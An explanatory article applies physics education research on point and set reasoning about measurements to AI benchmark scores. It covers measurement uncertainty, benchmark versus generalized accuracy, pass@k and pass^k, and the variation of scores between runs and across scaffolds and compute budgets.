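# Point and set readings of AI benchmark scores: does a single result show a model's true capability?

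## How physics students read one measurement and many

AI developers and outside researchers use benchmarks to measure what a model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and the result is usually one number, the percentage the model got right. Developers publish these percentages when they release a model, and buyers, journalists and regulators use them to rank models.

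Suppose a model answers 412 of a benchmark's 500 questions correctly, a score of 82.4%. Some readers will take that score to be the model's ability at that kind of question. If the test was run properly, they will conclude that a rival that scored 83.6% is better. Other readers will take the score as evidence about the model's ability. The model might have scored 81% or 84% on another attempt, or with 500 different questions of the same kind, so these readers won't rank the two models until they know how much the score tends to vary.

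Since the 1990s, physics education researchers have studied how students interpret laboratory measurements, and they call the two main habits the point paradigm and the set paradigm. In the point paradigm, a person treats a single reading as potentially the true value of the quantity being measured. In the set paradigm, a person treats each reading as partial information and combines all the readings into a best estimate with an interval around it. Applying these terms to AI scores is a new comparison with no earlier published use. The physics research is still useful here because it shows which parts of the set paradigm people learn easily and which they mostly don't.

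### The ball and the ramp

Much of the evidence comes from one instrument, the Physics Measurement Questionnaire. *Impact of a course transformation on students' reasoning about measurement uncertainty* (Pollard, Werth and colleagues, 2020) traces it to York in England, where researchers had studied how schoolchildren aged 9 to 16 thought about experimental data. A group at the University of Cape Town tried the York materials on first-year university students, found them unsuitable, and wrote its own version. The group also had to rework the York scheme for sorting the answers, which produced the point and set paradigms. *Point and set reasoning in practical science measurement by entering university freshmen* (Lubben, Campbell and Buffler, 2001) applied these paradigms to students who had not yet had any university teaching. It found that students who reasoned one way when collecting data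 tended to reason the same way when processing it.

The questionnaire's items, called "probes", all concern the same experiment. The experimenters release a ball from a height *h* on a wooden slope near the edge of a table. The ball rolls down, leaves the slope horizontally and lands on the floor at a distance *d* from the table, where it leaves a small mark on special paper. They measure *d* with a metre stick. Each probe describes a decision the experimenters face and gives two or three opinions about it. Students pick one and, more importantly, explain their choice in writing.

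In the first probe, a group has released the ball once from 400 mm and measured *d* as 436 mm. One imaginary student wants to repeat the release several more times, another wants to move on, and a third wants to repeat it exactly once. Respondents who want to repeat may be using either paradigm, depending on their reason. A respondent who wants more releases to make the average less uncertain is reasoning in sets. Pollard and colleagues count the answer as point reasoning if the purpose is to find out which readings were mistakes.

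Later probes hand the student two groups' results and ask for a comparison. Stump, Hughes and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing intro and beyond-intro students' reasoning about uncertainty*, used these distances, in millimetres:

| Release | Group A | Group B | Group D | Group E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 444 | 441 | 440 | 432 |
| 2 | 432 | 460 | 438 | 444 |
| 3 | 424 | 410 | 433 | 426 |
| 4 | 440 | 424 | 422 | 433 |
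| 5 | 435 | 440 | 432 | 440 |
| Average | 435 | 435 | 433 | 435 |

Groups A and B have the same average, but B's readings cover 50 mm and A's only 20 mm. The question is whose results are better. Groups D and E have averages 2 mm apart and nearly the same spread, and the question is whether their results agree. A set reasoner will say they do, because readings within each group typically differ from the average by about 7 mm. With that much spread, two averages of five releases could easily differ by 2 mm even if nothing about the two experiments was different.

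### What the two kinds of reasoner believe

*Effectiveness of a GUM-compliant course for teaching measurement* (Pillay, Buffler and colleagues, 2008) gives the fullest definitions. A point reasoner believes that measuring can determine the true value, that careful work can reduce the errors to zero, and that any single reading may already be the true value. When readings scatter, the point reasoner blames the surroundings or the experimenter and picks one reading as the result. A set reasoner believes that measurement always gives incomplete information, that no amount of care removes all the uncertainty, and that the readings together give a best approximation and an interval. To compare two results, the set reasoner looks at how far their intervals overlap.

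Some students' answers show a point reading. One who saw 423.7 mm on a digital scale called the distance exact, since "electronic things always make no mistakes". Another, given a list of scattered measurements, chose 434 mm because the ball had landed there more than once. A student comparing groups wrote that results with different averages cannot agree, whatever the individual measurements are. Other answers show a set reading. One student took a digital display of 433.0 mm to mean somewhere between 432.5 and 433.5 mm. Another, given an average of 432 mm, expected the ball to land slightly beyond or short of it on its next release.

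One of the answers that Pillay and colleagues classify as point reasoning came from a student who had a proper average, 432 mm, and approved of averaging. The student declared the distance to be exactly 432 mm and predicted that a dozen more experiments would give the same average. So a person can collect many readings, average them correctly, and still treat the average as a point. Benchmark scores are easy to misread this way because a score is already an average over hundreds of marked answers, which makes it look like the product of set reasoning even if nobody has asked how uncertain it is.

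### What a laboratory course changed

In *Impact of a conventional introductory laboratory course on the understanding of measurement* (2008), Volkwyn, Allie and colleagues asked whether strong students simply outgrow point reasoning. Earlier research had mostly covered students who were not majoring in physics. Volkwyn and colleagues followed 53 physics majors at Cape Town, most of whom had been taught science well at school, through a year of ordinary laboratory work. The students did twelve three-hour experiments, such as checking Boyle's law or measuring the acceleration of a falling body. The course opened with lectures on measurement and uncertainty, and students had to give an uncertainty for their calculated results in every experiment.

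The students answered six probes before the course and eight after it. Volkwyn and colleagues counted a student as a consistent set reasoner in an area only if every answer in that area fitted the set paradigm. The brackets give 95% intervals, which allow for the small number of students.

| Area | Consistent set reasoning before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data (whether and why to repeat) | 70% (56–82) | 98% (90–99.95) |
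| Processing data (averaging, drawing a trend line) | 70% (56–82) | 91% (79–97) |
| Comparing two data sets | 0% (0–7) | 19% (9–32) |
| Comparing two results stated with means and standard deviations | no probe | 58% (44–72) |

By the end, nearly all the students repeated measurements and averaged them for reasons that fitted the set paradigm. But five students who calculated a mean from repeated readings still drew the line on a graph from point to point or through as many points as possible.

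Before the course, none of the 53 students used set reasoning on both comparison probes, and 35 used it on one. Almost all of those 35 recognized that a smaller spread meant a better measurement, but didn't consider spread when deciding whether two different averages agreed. After the course, 28 of the 35 still mixed point and set reasoning, and ten of all the students used set reasoning consistently.

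Volkwyn and colleagues used two comparison probes before the course and three after it, so consistency was harder to achieve the second time. The true improvement may be somewhat larger than the rise from 0% to 19%, but it would have to be much larger to resemble the results for collecting and processing.

The last row of the table should worry a teacher. When a probe supplied each group's mean and standard deviation (how far readings typically lie from their mean), 31 students used set reasoning. Only nine of them did so throughout the rest of the questionnaire. The other 22 could apply the formal rule when given these statistics, but did not think of spread when they saw raw readings. Volkwyn and colleagues point out that an ordinary examination would have credited about three-fifths of the class with mastering data analysis.

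The counts also suggest that students learn to compare data sets last. Ten students passed all the comparison probes, and ten reasoned in sets in all three areas. These must be the same ten, because reasoning in sets in all three areas required passing the comparison probes. So everyone who could compare could also repeat and average, while 38 students could process data properly but could not reliably compare. Good preparation didn't help much with comparison. In an earlier Cape Town group of students who were not physics majors, only about 40% reasoned consistently in sets when collecting and processing data, far fewer than among the majors, but 21% did so when comparing, against 19% of the majors.

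So people learn to repeat measurements and average them before they learn to compare the results. This matters for benchmark scores because most readers want to compare them. A developer who runs a test five times and reports the mean has done what 91% of the physics students could do. But deciding whether 82.4% and 83.6% differ requires the kind of comparison that four out of five students got wrong at least some of the time.

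### The vocabulary of the GUM

The Cape Town researchers partly blame the way laboratories teach data analysis. The traditional method draws conclusions from the frequencies in a large set of readings, roughly 20 or more, but students often take only five, or one. The method doesn't cover single readings, so teachers fall back on rules of thumb. It also has elaborate mathematics for scatter but very little for faults that affect every reading alike. The researchers also think the word "error" does harm, because it suggests that there is a correct result, which the instructor knows and the student has missed.

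Their alternative was the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), the international standard that calibration laboratories and standards institutes follow. Its central document, *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), is a lightly corrected edition of a 1995 text. A newer introduction to the guide (JCGM, 2023) sets out the main terms.

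The measurand is the quantity that someone intends to measure, so it depends on what they want to know. In the ramp experiment, it could be the distance for this ball on this afternoon or the distance for any ball of the same kind, and a given set of readings gives more information about one than the other. Measurement uncertainty is the doubt about the measurand's true value that remains after the measurement. A result normally consists of the measured value and its uncertainty. JCGM's broad view of measurement could include a test of software, since the process may be essentially computational and the object may be virtual.

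A reading can differ from the quantity being measured in two ways. A random deviation varies between repetitions, and averaging many of them reduces its effect. A systematic deviation is the same in every repetition, so averaging does not reduce it. If the zero of the metre stick is 2 mm from the table's edge, every measured distance is off by 2 mm, and so is the average of a thousand measurements.

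The GUM also distinguishes two ways of estimating an uncertainty. A Type A evaluation uses the statistics of repeated readings. A Type B evaluation uses other knowledge, such as the maker's specification, earlier measurements or the experimenter's judgement. The types classify the evidence, so they don't correspond to random and systematic deviations, which describe how the readings behave. An experimenter with only one reading can still estimate the random part by Type B, from experience with similar equipment. A digital display that shows the same figure every time also needs a Type B evaluation, because it rounds.

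An uncertainty budget lists every source of uncertainty in a result, with the size of each and the combined total. Here is one for Group D's average of 433 mm. The scatter comes from the group's five readings, and the other two sources are invented for the example. Every entry is a standard deviation in millimetres. The standard deviation of an average is called its standard error, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the average.

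| Source | Evaluation | With 5 releases | With 500 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter between releases | Type A | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| Zero of the stick, off by up to 2 mm either way | Type B | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Markings on the stick, good to 0.5 mm | Type B | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Combined | | 3.3 | 1.2 |

The total is smaller than the sum because independent deviations partly cancel, so one adds their squares and takes the square root. With five releases, nearly all the uncertainty comes from scatter, and the obvious remedy is more releases. With 500 releases, the scatter has almost gone and most of the uncertainty comes from the position of the stick. Reporting only the scatter, 0.3 mm, would then overstate the experiment's precision about fourfold. JCGM warns that leaving out an important source of uncertainty can make results look incompatible when they are not, or lead to a wrong decision about whether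 a product meets its specification.

### Teaching with the GUM

Pillay and colleagues tested a course on these lines with 76 first-year students at Cape Town. The students were in a four-year programme for black South Africans from educationally disadvantaged backgrounds, and most had done little or no laboratory work at school. About eight of the year's 24 laboratory sessions covered measurement. The workbook began with single readings, on digital and analogue scales, so that students learned about uncertainty before they encountered scatter. It then presented scatter as one of several sources of uncertainty. Students first listed everything that might have influenced a result and judged whether each effect was large or small. Only later did they quantify the effects and draw up an uncertainty budget. The tutors also needed training, because they tended to slip back into the methods they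 had used as students.

The physics majors improved most on the probe where they had done worst, in which two groups have different averages and the same spread. Of the 76 students, 6 used set reasoning on this probe before the course and 57 did after it. On the probe with equal averages and different spreads, the number rose from 18 to 49. The number of students who believed a digital display was exact fell from 39 to 7.

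Any year of laboratory work might have changed how the students reasoned, so the comparison with another group matters more than the before-and-after figures. Pillay and colleagues used a control group of 70 students from an earlier year, who came from similar backgrounds, entered the same programme and did similar experiments, but learned the traditional analysis. At the end, 49 of the 76 students on the new course (64%) were consistent set reasoners, compared with 27 of the 70 in the control group (39%). Nine students in the control group were still consistent point reasoners, compared with none on the new course.

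Pillay and colleagues report a chi-squared of 26.5, but their published counts give about 16. Chi-squared measures how far the two groups' results depart from what one would expect if the teaching made no difference. A value as large as 16 would still arise by chance only about three times in ten thousand, so the error doesn't change the conclusion. The study's design is a bigger reason for caution. Students were not randomly assigned to the courses, the two groups studied in different years, and the researchers who evaluated the new course had also written it.

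Pillay and colleagues also treat their 64% as directly comparable to the 19% that Volkwyn and colleagues found among physics majors, which is harder to accept. The control group had weaker preparation than the majors and followed the same traditional approach, yet it scored 39%, about twice the majors' figure. A difference in the scoring rules is a likelier explanation than the majors' stronger preparation. The majors had to reason in sets on three comparison probes, one of which used data that the students in Pillay and colleagues' study never saw. Pillay and colleagues required set reasoning on both of their comparison probes and any five of the other seven. The fair estimate of the GUM course's effect is the gap between the control group's 39% and 64%, which is still large for a change in how one teaches the same laboratory year.

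### Where the two categories run out

Most students mix point and set reasoning. Before the GUM course, 68 of the 76 students did. Stump and colleagues surveyed 585 students at ten American universities and found that the kind of reasoning students used depended greatly on the task. Among introductory students, 67% used set reasoning to judge which of two equal averages was the better result, but only 25% used it to judge whether two different averages agreed. Among more advanced students, the figures were 77% and 58%. They found no effect of advanced laboratory courses or experimental research experience among the advanced students.

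The same advice can also come from either paradigm. According to *Student evaluation of more or better experimental data* (White, Stump and colleagues, 2020), a student who says "take more data" may want a better average, or may want to practice until one reading is perfect. The researchers asked 19 advanced students what would happen to a histogram of results if a hundred more students did the ball experiment. The uncertainty of the average would shrink, but the histogram would not narrow, because the new students' results would scatter as widely as the old ones if they used the same equipment. Several of those interviewed expected it to narrow. In the survey by Stump and colleagues, about a quarter of the introductory students and a third of the advanced ones made the same mistake, which differs from point reasoning but isn't correct set reasoning either.

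Students' answers also depend on the setting. Smith, Chodkowski and Holmes (2019), in *Context of authority may affect students' evaluations of measurement*, asked students at Cornell University to choose between two values for the local acceleration due to gravity. One was their own measurement, 9.790 ± 0.005 m/s², and the other was a 1921 textbook's value, 9.8029 m/s², which had more digits and no stated uncertainty. When students were told to imagine measuring with a friend, 27% of 91 preferred their own value. When they were told to imagine working with a Cornell research group and brand new equipment, 68% of 31 did, although the two values were the same. These were different students in different semesters, and the second group was small, but the difference is large enough to suggest that many people judge a measurement by who made it. Few students in either group argued explicitly that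 a measurement has one exact value, so the point paradigm alone does not explain the preference for the textbook.

The answers are also hard to score. Pollard and colleagues found that the Cape Town categories missed much of what students at the University of Colorado Boulder wrote, and built a new scheme with 12 to 16 categories for each probe. If a student writes only that more data would be good, the reply fits neither paradigm, and the scorer cannot ask what the student meant. In *Survey of physics reasoning on uncertainty concepts in experiments*, Vignal, Geschwind and colleagues (2023) give the labour of reading open answers and the differences between institutions as two of their reasons for developing another test. They also object that the questionnaire covers a narrow range of ideas, mainly how repeated readings are distributed.

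That narrowness is the most serious limit on using the paradigms outside the teaching laboratory. Pollard and colleagues state that the two paradigms concern statistical scatter and leave out systematic deviations, which do not average out. A person could apply set reasoning correctly to 500 releases and still not check the stick for error. Experts also do things that look point-like. A physicist who sees one strange reading will often stop to look for its cause, and may find a fault in the apparatus that averaging would have hidden. The set paradigm therefore handles scatter well but is not enough to establish whether a result is right.

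None of the researchers uses "point" as a criticism. Volkwyn and colleagues say that the label should not even be used to identify misconceptions, because students draw on whatever pieces of knowledge a task brings to mind, and everyday measuring seldom requires an interval. A cook weighing flour, for example, doesn't need one. It makes sense to apply the label to how a person reads a particular number, and to expect the same person to read the next number differently.

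### The parts of an AI test

In AI evaluation, a run is one complete pass of a model through all the questions or tasks of a benchmark. The prompt is the text the model receives before it answers, which includes the question, instructions about how to answer and perhaps some worked examples. The grader is whatever marks the answer, which may be an answer key, a set of software tests, a person or another model.

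A language model builds its answer one piece at a time, each piece a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software picks one. The temperature setting controls how the software picks. At a low temperature it nearly always picks the most likely piece, and at a higher temperature it picks less likely pieces more often. The seed is the number that starts the random-number generator behind these picks, so two runs with the same seed should in principle make the same picks.

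Repeating a run with a new seed is roughly like releasing the ball again. The scores vary, but their average becomes more stable with more runs. The prompt and the grader are more like the metre stick, because an error in them affects every run. If the answer key is wrong for ten of the 500 questions, averaging a hundred runs does not reduce that error.

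## Deciding what a benchmark score is meant to measure

Whether a score of 82.4% is close to the truth depends on what it is meant to measure. As in the ramp experiment, there are several possible measurands. The score may estimate the model's benchmark accuracy, which is how well it does on those 500 questions. It may estimate the model's generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of questions that the 500 represent. Or it may be evidence of an underlying ability, such as skill at mathematics, which the tester infers from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

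### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, formally defines the two accuracies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the report in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3.

Benchmark accuracy is a model's expected score on exactly the questions in the benchmark. It is an expected score because the model's answers can vary randomly. If a model gets a question right nine times in ten, that question contributes 0.9 to the total, whether or not the model answered it correctly in the actual test. Generalized accuracy also averages over all the other questions that could equally well have been in the benchmark.

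With enough runs, a tester can measure benchmark accuracy as precisely as they like. More runs also improve an estimate of generalized accuracy, but only up to a point, because every run uses the same 500 questions. Those questions may happen to suit the model, and the tester could find that out only by using new ones.

This is why two models can differ in benchmark accuracy when there is no good evidence that they differ in generalized accuracy. If the models that answered 412 and 418 of the 500 questions correctly give the same answers every time, the second has the higher benchmark accuracy by 1.2 points. Suppose, though, that they disagree on only 60 questions, of which the second model gets 33 right and the first gets 27. A fair coin tossed 60 times lands heads 33 or more times about a quarter of the time, so the first model could easily score higher on 500 new questions of the same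 kind.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares methods of calculating an interval on GPQA-Diamond. The usual method averages the results over the questions and estimates the uncertainty of that average from how much the results vary between questions. The interval is valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it includes uncertainty from the choice of questions, which the tester has already fixed.

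So the same data can have two different intervals, both correct, and a reader who sees "82.4%, plus or minus 3" needs to know which accuracy it describes. NIST leaves the choice to the evaluator. A company that has turned its own 500 routine queries into a test may care only about accuracy on those queries. Most people who quote a benchmark want to make a broader claim, so generalized accuracy is the natural choice for them.

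Generalized accuracy is also harder to defend. The calculation treats the questions as a random sample from a population, but nobody has a list of all difficult chemistry questions to sample from. Test writers use the questions they can find or think of. If these differ from the questions a user will ask, the interval around generalized accuracy will be too narrow for that user, even if the tester calculated it correctly.

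### Inferring an ability

A plain average counts all questions equally, so it depends on how hard the questions were. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) says this is why testing a model on only part of a benchmark to save money often produces an unreliable score. The traditional remedy is item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each test taker's ability together.

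In the theory's simplest form, each model has an ability *a*, each question has a difficulty *d*, and the probability of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^(*d* − *a*)). A model has a 50% chance of answering correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, about 73% when its ability is one unit higher, and about 27% when it is one unit lower. A model of ability 1 will therefore score about 73% on questions of difficulty 0, while a model of ability 2 will score about 50% on questions of difficulty 2. Ranking these models by average score puts the weaker one first, but a fit that accounts for difficulty can correct the order if it has enough answers to estimate the difficulties.

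Keller and colleagues use a related technique, the generalized linear mixed model, which also estimates a latent ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question. It treats the difficulties as draws from a wider distribution and can use these estimates to calculate generalized accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, its estimates were close to the plain averages, with narrower intervals. The extra precision comes from extra assumptions about how difficulty and ability combine, and if those are wrong, the intervals may be too narrow.

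The estimated difficulties show that chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels, which ranged from hard undergraduate level to expert, bore little relation to which questions were hard for the models. Either different things are hard for people and models, or the labels were poor.

An ability estimated this way has no natural unit. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines results from many benchmarks into one capability score for each model, but says it is unclear what a score of 3 means. Such a score can be used to rank models or track progress, but it can't show a buyer how many invoices out of a hundred a model will process correctly.

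### The average, the ceiling and the floor

Besides choosing a population of questions, the tester has to decide whether to measure only the average result or also how much the results vary. A laboratory takes the mean of its readings as the best estimate because scatter usually hides the quantity of interest. Sometimes, though, the scatter itself matters. Someone trying to catch a ball in a narrow cup needs to know how widely the landings scatter, which the mean doesn't show. People who use language models often need to know the scatter too, because they receive individual answers rather than an average.

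Two measures describe a model's success over several tries. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* independent tries at a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks. It became common in tests of code-writing models, where software can check each attempt. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"), the probability that all *k* tries succeed, in *τ-bench*. They were testing customer-service agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. A shop needs such an agent to handle the same request properly every time.

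If a model solves a task with probability *p*, then pass@k for that task is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^k is *p*^*k*. Compare a model that solves every task with probability 0.7 and a model that always solves the same 70% of tasks:

| Model | One try | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every task with probability 0.7 | 70% | 99.8% | 16.8% |
| Always solves the same 70% of tasks | 70% | 70% | 70% |

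The erratic model fails all five tries with probability 0.3^5, or 0.2%, so it almost always succeeds at least once. It succeeds on all five with probability 0.7^5, or 16.8%. More tries don't change the steady model's score.

Both models would average 70% over any number of runs. In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University point out that a company can find out which tasks the steady model fails and give them to someone else, but it can't do that with a model that fails on different tasks each time.

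Real models fall between these extremes. NIST's summary describes two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. One consists of word problems about small tables, and the other involves judging whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent from one try to the next on the table problems than on the logic problems, and more of the variation on the table problems lay between questions.

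Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave models 20 tries at each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model with public weights, succeeded in 51.7% of all its tries. It solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once and 10.9% every time, so its results were inconsistent on about 78% of them. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of its tries and solved 47.5% of the tasks every time. Its average is about 15 points higher than Qwen's, but for a buyer who needs a task to work 20 times out of 20, Opus 5 succeeds on more than four times as many tasks.

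Pass@k and pass^k can be estimated without bias by counting combinations of the tries that took place. Suppose a model succeeds in seven of ten tries at a task. Ten tries form 45 pairs, of which 3 contain two failures and 21 contain two successes, so the estimates are 42/45, or 93%, for pass@2 and 21/45, or 47%, for pass^2. Putting *p* = 0.7 into the formulas instead gives 91% and 49%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this second method underestimates pass@k on average, and by similar reasoning it overestimates pass^k.

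Which measure to use depends on how the result will be used. A programmer with a good set of tests can run a model five times and keep a version that passes, so pass@5 describes what the programmer will get. Someone who lets an agent issue refunds unsupervised should look at pass^k. A risk assessor who wants to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack needs to know its best performance, since an attacker can discard the failures. The NIST draft that the Princeton researchers commented on recognizes that "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior". The value of an improvement also varies. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI agents, notes that a rise from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than a rise from 40% to 45%.

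Some researchers go further and treat the ceiling as the model's capability. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses pass@3 to indicate capability, one-try accuracy for expected performance, and pass^3 for reliability. The choice of three tries is arbitrary, and accuracy can keep rising with more. METR quotes results for AlphaCode, an early code-writing system, whose accuracy rose from nearly zero on one try to over 15% with a thousand tries and over 30% with a million. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) also stresses that pass@k describes repeated tries by the current model and puts no bound on what the model might do after further training.

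Pass@k can also be worthless. A program that guesses at random on four-option questions has a pass@20 of 99.7%. The measure is useful only when a lucky guess is very unlikely and somebody can tell which tries succeeded.

### When one success is enough

An open mathematical problem meets both conditions. In May 2026, a model at OpenAI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs in a finite set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, and a correct proof can't be guessed the way a multiple-choice answer can. One correct proof is enough to show that the model can solve this problem, even if it had failed a thousand times before.

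This resembles the point paradigm because a single result settles whether a success exists, but that result doesn't show how often the model succeeds. METR mentions that OpenAI also reported how the probability of solving the problem changed with the amount of computing the model could use. That probability is a separate measurand, and estimating it requires many tries and an interval.

Checking answers matters more for an existence claim than for an average. If a grader wrongly passes one answer in a thousand, the average hardly changes, but a single "success" in thousands of tries may well be the grader's mistake. The tester must also rule out that the model had seen the solution before, which is easier with a problem that nobody had solved.

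Failures are much weaker evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that results depend so much on the examples and the prompt that it is difficult to prove a system can't do something dangerous. Even with a fixed prompt, a model that succeeds once in a hundred tries on average has an 82% chance of failing 20 times in a row. Someone who can make 300 independent tries with the same model has a 95% chance of at least one success. A safety test that stops after 20 tries would probably miss this ability, so its report should give the number of tries instead of saying that the model lacks the ability.

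### Whether a model has a true capability

So far the testing conditions have stayed fixed: the prompt, the tools, the reasoning effort, and the limit on how much text the model may read and write. Researchers disagree about whether a model has a true capability independent of these conditions.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, states the realist view. It adopts the psychologist Denny Borsboom's definition, under which a test is valid for an ability if the ability exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. The test taker has the ability independently of any particular test. If a model does worse when the same question is formatted in bullet points, a realist would conclude that the test is picking up something irrelevant and that the model's reasoning ability has not changed. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety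 of Large Language Models* (2024) describes an even stronger version, in which a model counts as able to add if any circuit in its network performs addition, whether or not that circuit is active when someone asks for a sum.

According to *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a model's capability is a curve showing how its score changes with its computing budget, and no single number can replace it. The budget is counted in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. With 2.5 million tokens in AISI's cybersecurity tests, the most advanced models had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance of completing tasks that take about 14 hours. On HealthBench, a medical test, a larger budget made no such difference because every model stopped improving within the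 usual budget.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the cybersecurity tests behind these curves, a model received feedback on whether it had succeeded and could continue if it had not. Part of the benefit of a larger budget is therefore more chances to be right, so these curves are closer to pass@k than to accuracy on one try. That suits an assessment of what an attacker could achieve, but it would overstate how well a model serves users who can't tell when an answer is wrong.

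Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that organizes a model's steps and gives it tools. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a test for general assistants. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 points between its best and worst scaffolds, compared with 6 points for GPT-5.5. The 28-point gap excludes attempts spoiled by a software fault, and counting those as wrong reduces it to 14 points. The worst scaffold also had different tools from the other two, so the tools may explain some of the gap.

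A realist can accept all these results. A runner's time depends on the shoes and the track, but runners still differ in fitness. The comparison is less reassuring because Starace found that better conditions didn't help every model equally, and AISI found that newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones. METR believes that on most tasks today, AI agents do better than people when the budget is small, and people do better when it is large. When the ranking changes with the budget, we can't say which is more capable without specifying the budget.

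The Stanford chapter itself explains a further difficulty with the realist view. Suppose models that do well on two coding tests also tend to do well on two mathematics tests. The models may have two separate abilities that tend to occur together, or one general ability that affects all four scores, plus a smaller skill specific to each subject. Both theories can predict exactly the same pattern of scores, so we can't tell which is right from any amount of this kind of test data. The chapter recommends other kinds of evidence, including experiments that change the supposed cause. For example, if training improves a model's reasoning, its scores should rise on every test that depends on reasoning, not only those that resemble the training material.

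*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that evaluators don't need to assume a hidden trait. It proposes measuring how well a model performs across a broad range of tasks and how its success falls as the tasks get harder, since two models with the same average may fail on different tasks. It argues that an "intelligence" behind the results adds nothing to these measurements. The proposal still needs a scale of difficulty, and NIST's results for GPQA-Diamond suggest that a scale drawn up by people may not match how hard the tasks are for models.

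The operational view is also hard to reconcile with ordinary statements that its supporters make. AISI says that tests with small budgets underestimate capability. But if capability is simply the curve, a score at 2.5 million tokens is a correct point on it and underestimates nothing. AISI can still make the clear, testable claim that the score is lower than the model would reach with a budget that some users will be able to afford. A buyer, though, will use prompts and tasks that nobody has tested. To predict how the model will do on them, the buyer has to assume that something about the model carries over from the test, and this is most of what a realist means by an ability.

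The dispute could narrow if abilities estimated under one set of conditions predicted scores under very different ones. Until someone shows this for a particular ability, a tester can better justify defining the measured quantity to include the conditions. For the 82.4% score, that quantity might be the expected one-try accuracy of this version of the model on questions of this kind, with this prompt, these tools and a budget of 100,000 tokens per question.

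## Running the same test again

If a tester fixes all these conditions and gives the same model the same 500 questions again, the score will usually change. This variation between runs corresponds to the scatter of the ball's landing points.

### How a changed word becomes a failed task

The variation starts with the random choice of each token. Two runs soon diverge, even when one token is very likely at each step. If the most likely token has a probability of 99% at every step, two runs have about a one in seven chance of still being identical after 100 tokens, and a model may write thousands of tokens before it answers.

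The first difference between two runs is often harmless, such as a synonym. But a model computes each new token from all the text before it, including its own, so the two runs then sample from different probabilities. On a short factual question, both will probably still reach the same answer. An agent's runs are more likely to diverge, because a different sentence can lead to a different command, which returns different information.

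Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, traced one such case. They twice asked the model Qwen3-32B to change the part of Django, a web framework, that splits long lists into pages. Both runs used temperature zero, which should in theory have made them identical. The first 93 tokens were the same. Then the model's reasoning turned to searching for the relevant code in one run and to checking the source in the other. In the first, it searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole directory, looked at the code more carefully and solved the task. The example shows how early two runs can separate, but they had many later chances to diverge, so we can't conclude that the first differing word caused the failure.

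Small chances of failure at each step of a long task also add up to a large uncertainty about the result. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaaS-Bench*, tested agents on office work that runs across several web applications, with a series of checkpoints in each task. They point out that an agent with a 95% chance of passing each of 12 independent checkpoints has only a 54% chance of passing them all. Repeated attempts disagree most when the chance of success is near 50%. Bjarnason and colleagues expect variation to grow as tasks get longer, but by the same arithmetic this should hold only up to a point. With 50 checkpoints, the agent would succeed 8% of the time, so most repeats would agree because they would fail.

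The test environment can also change between runs. A website may respond slowly, a program may run out of memory, or the company that hosts the model may change the machines it runs on without telling anyone.

### How far scores move

Bjarnason and colleagues measured the variation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real requests to fix or extend open-source software, which software tests grade. They used three models with public weights and two scaffolds: nano-agent, a minimal one they wrote themselves, and R2E-Gym, which has more features. They ran each of the six combinations ten times at each of two temperatures, which makes 60,000 attempts. At the temperatures that the models' developers recommend, the average scores and their standard deviations between runs were:

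| Model | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 23.9% ± 1.4 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 34.4% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 34.9% ± 1.5 |

Across all twelve sets of ten runs, the gap between the best and worst scores in a set ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. The standard deviation is the more useful figure because the gap between best and worst tends to grow with the number of runs. Ten draws from a bell curve typically span about three standard deviations.

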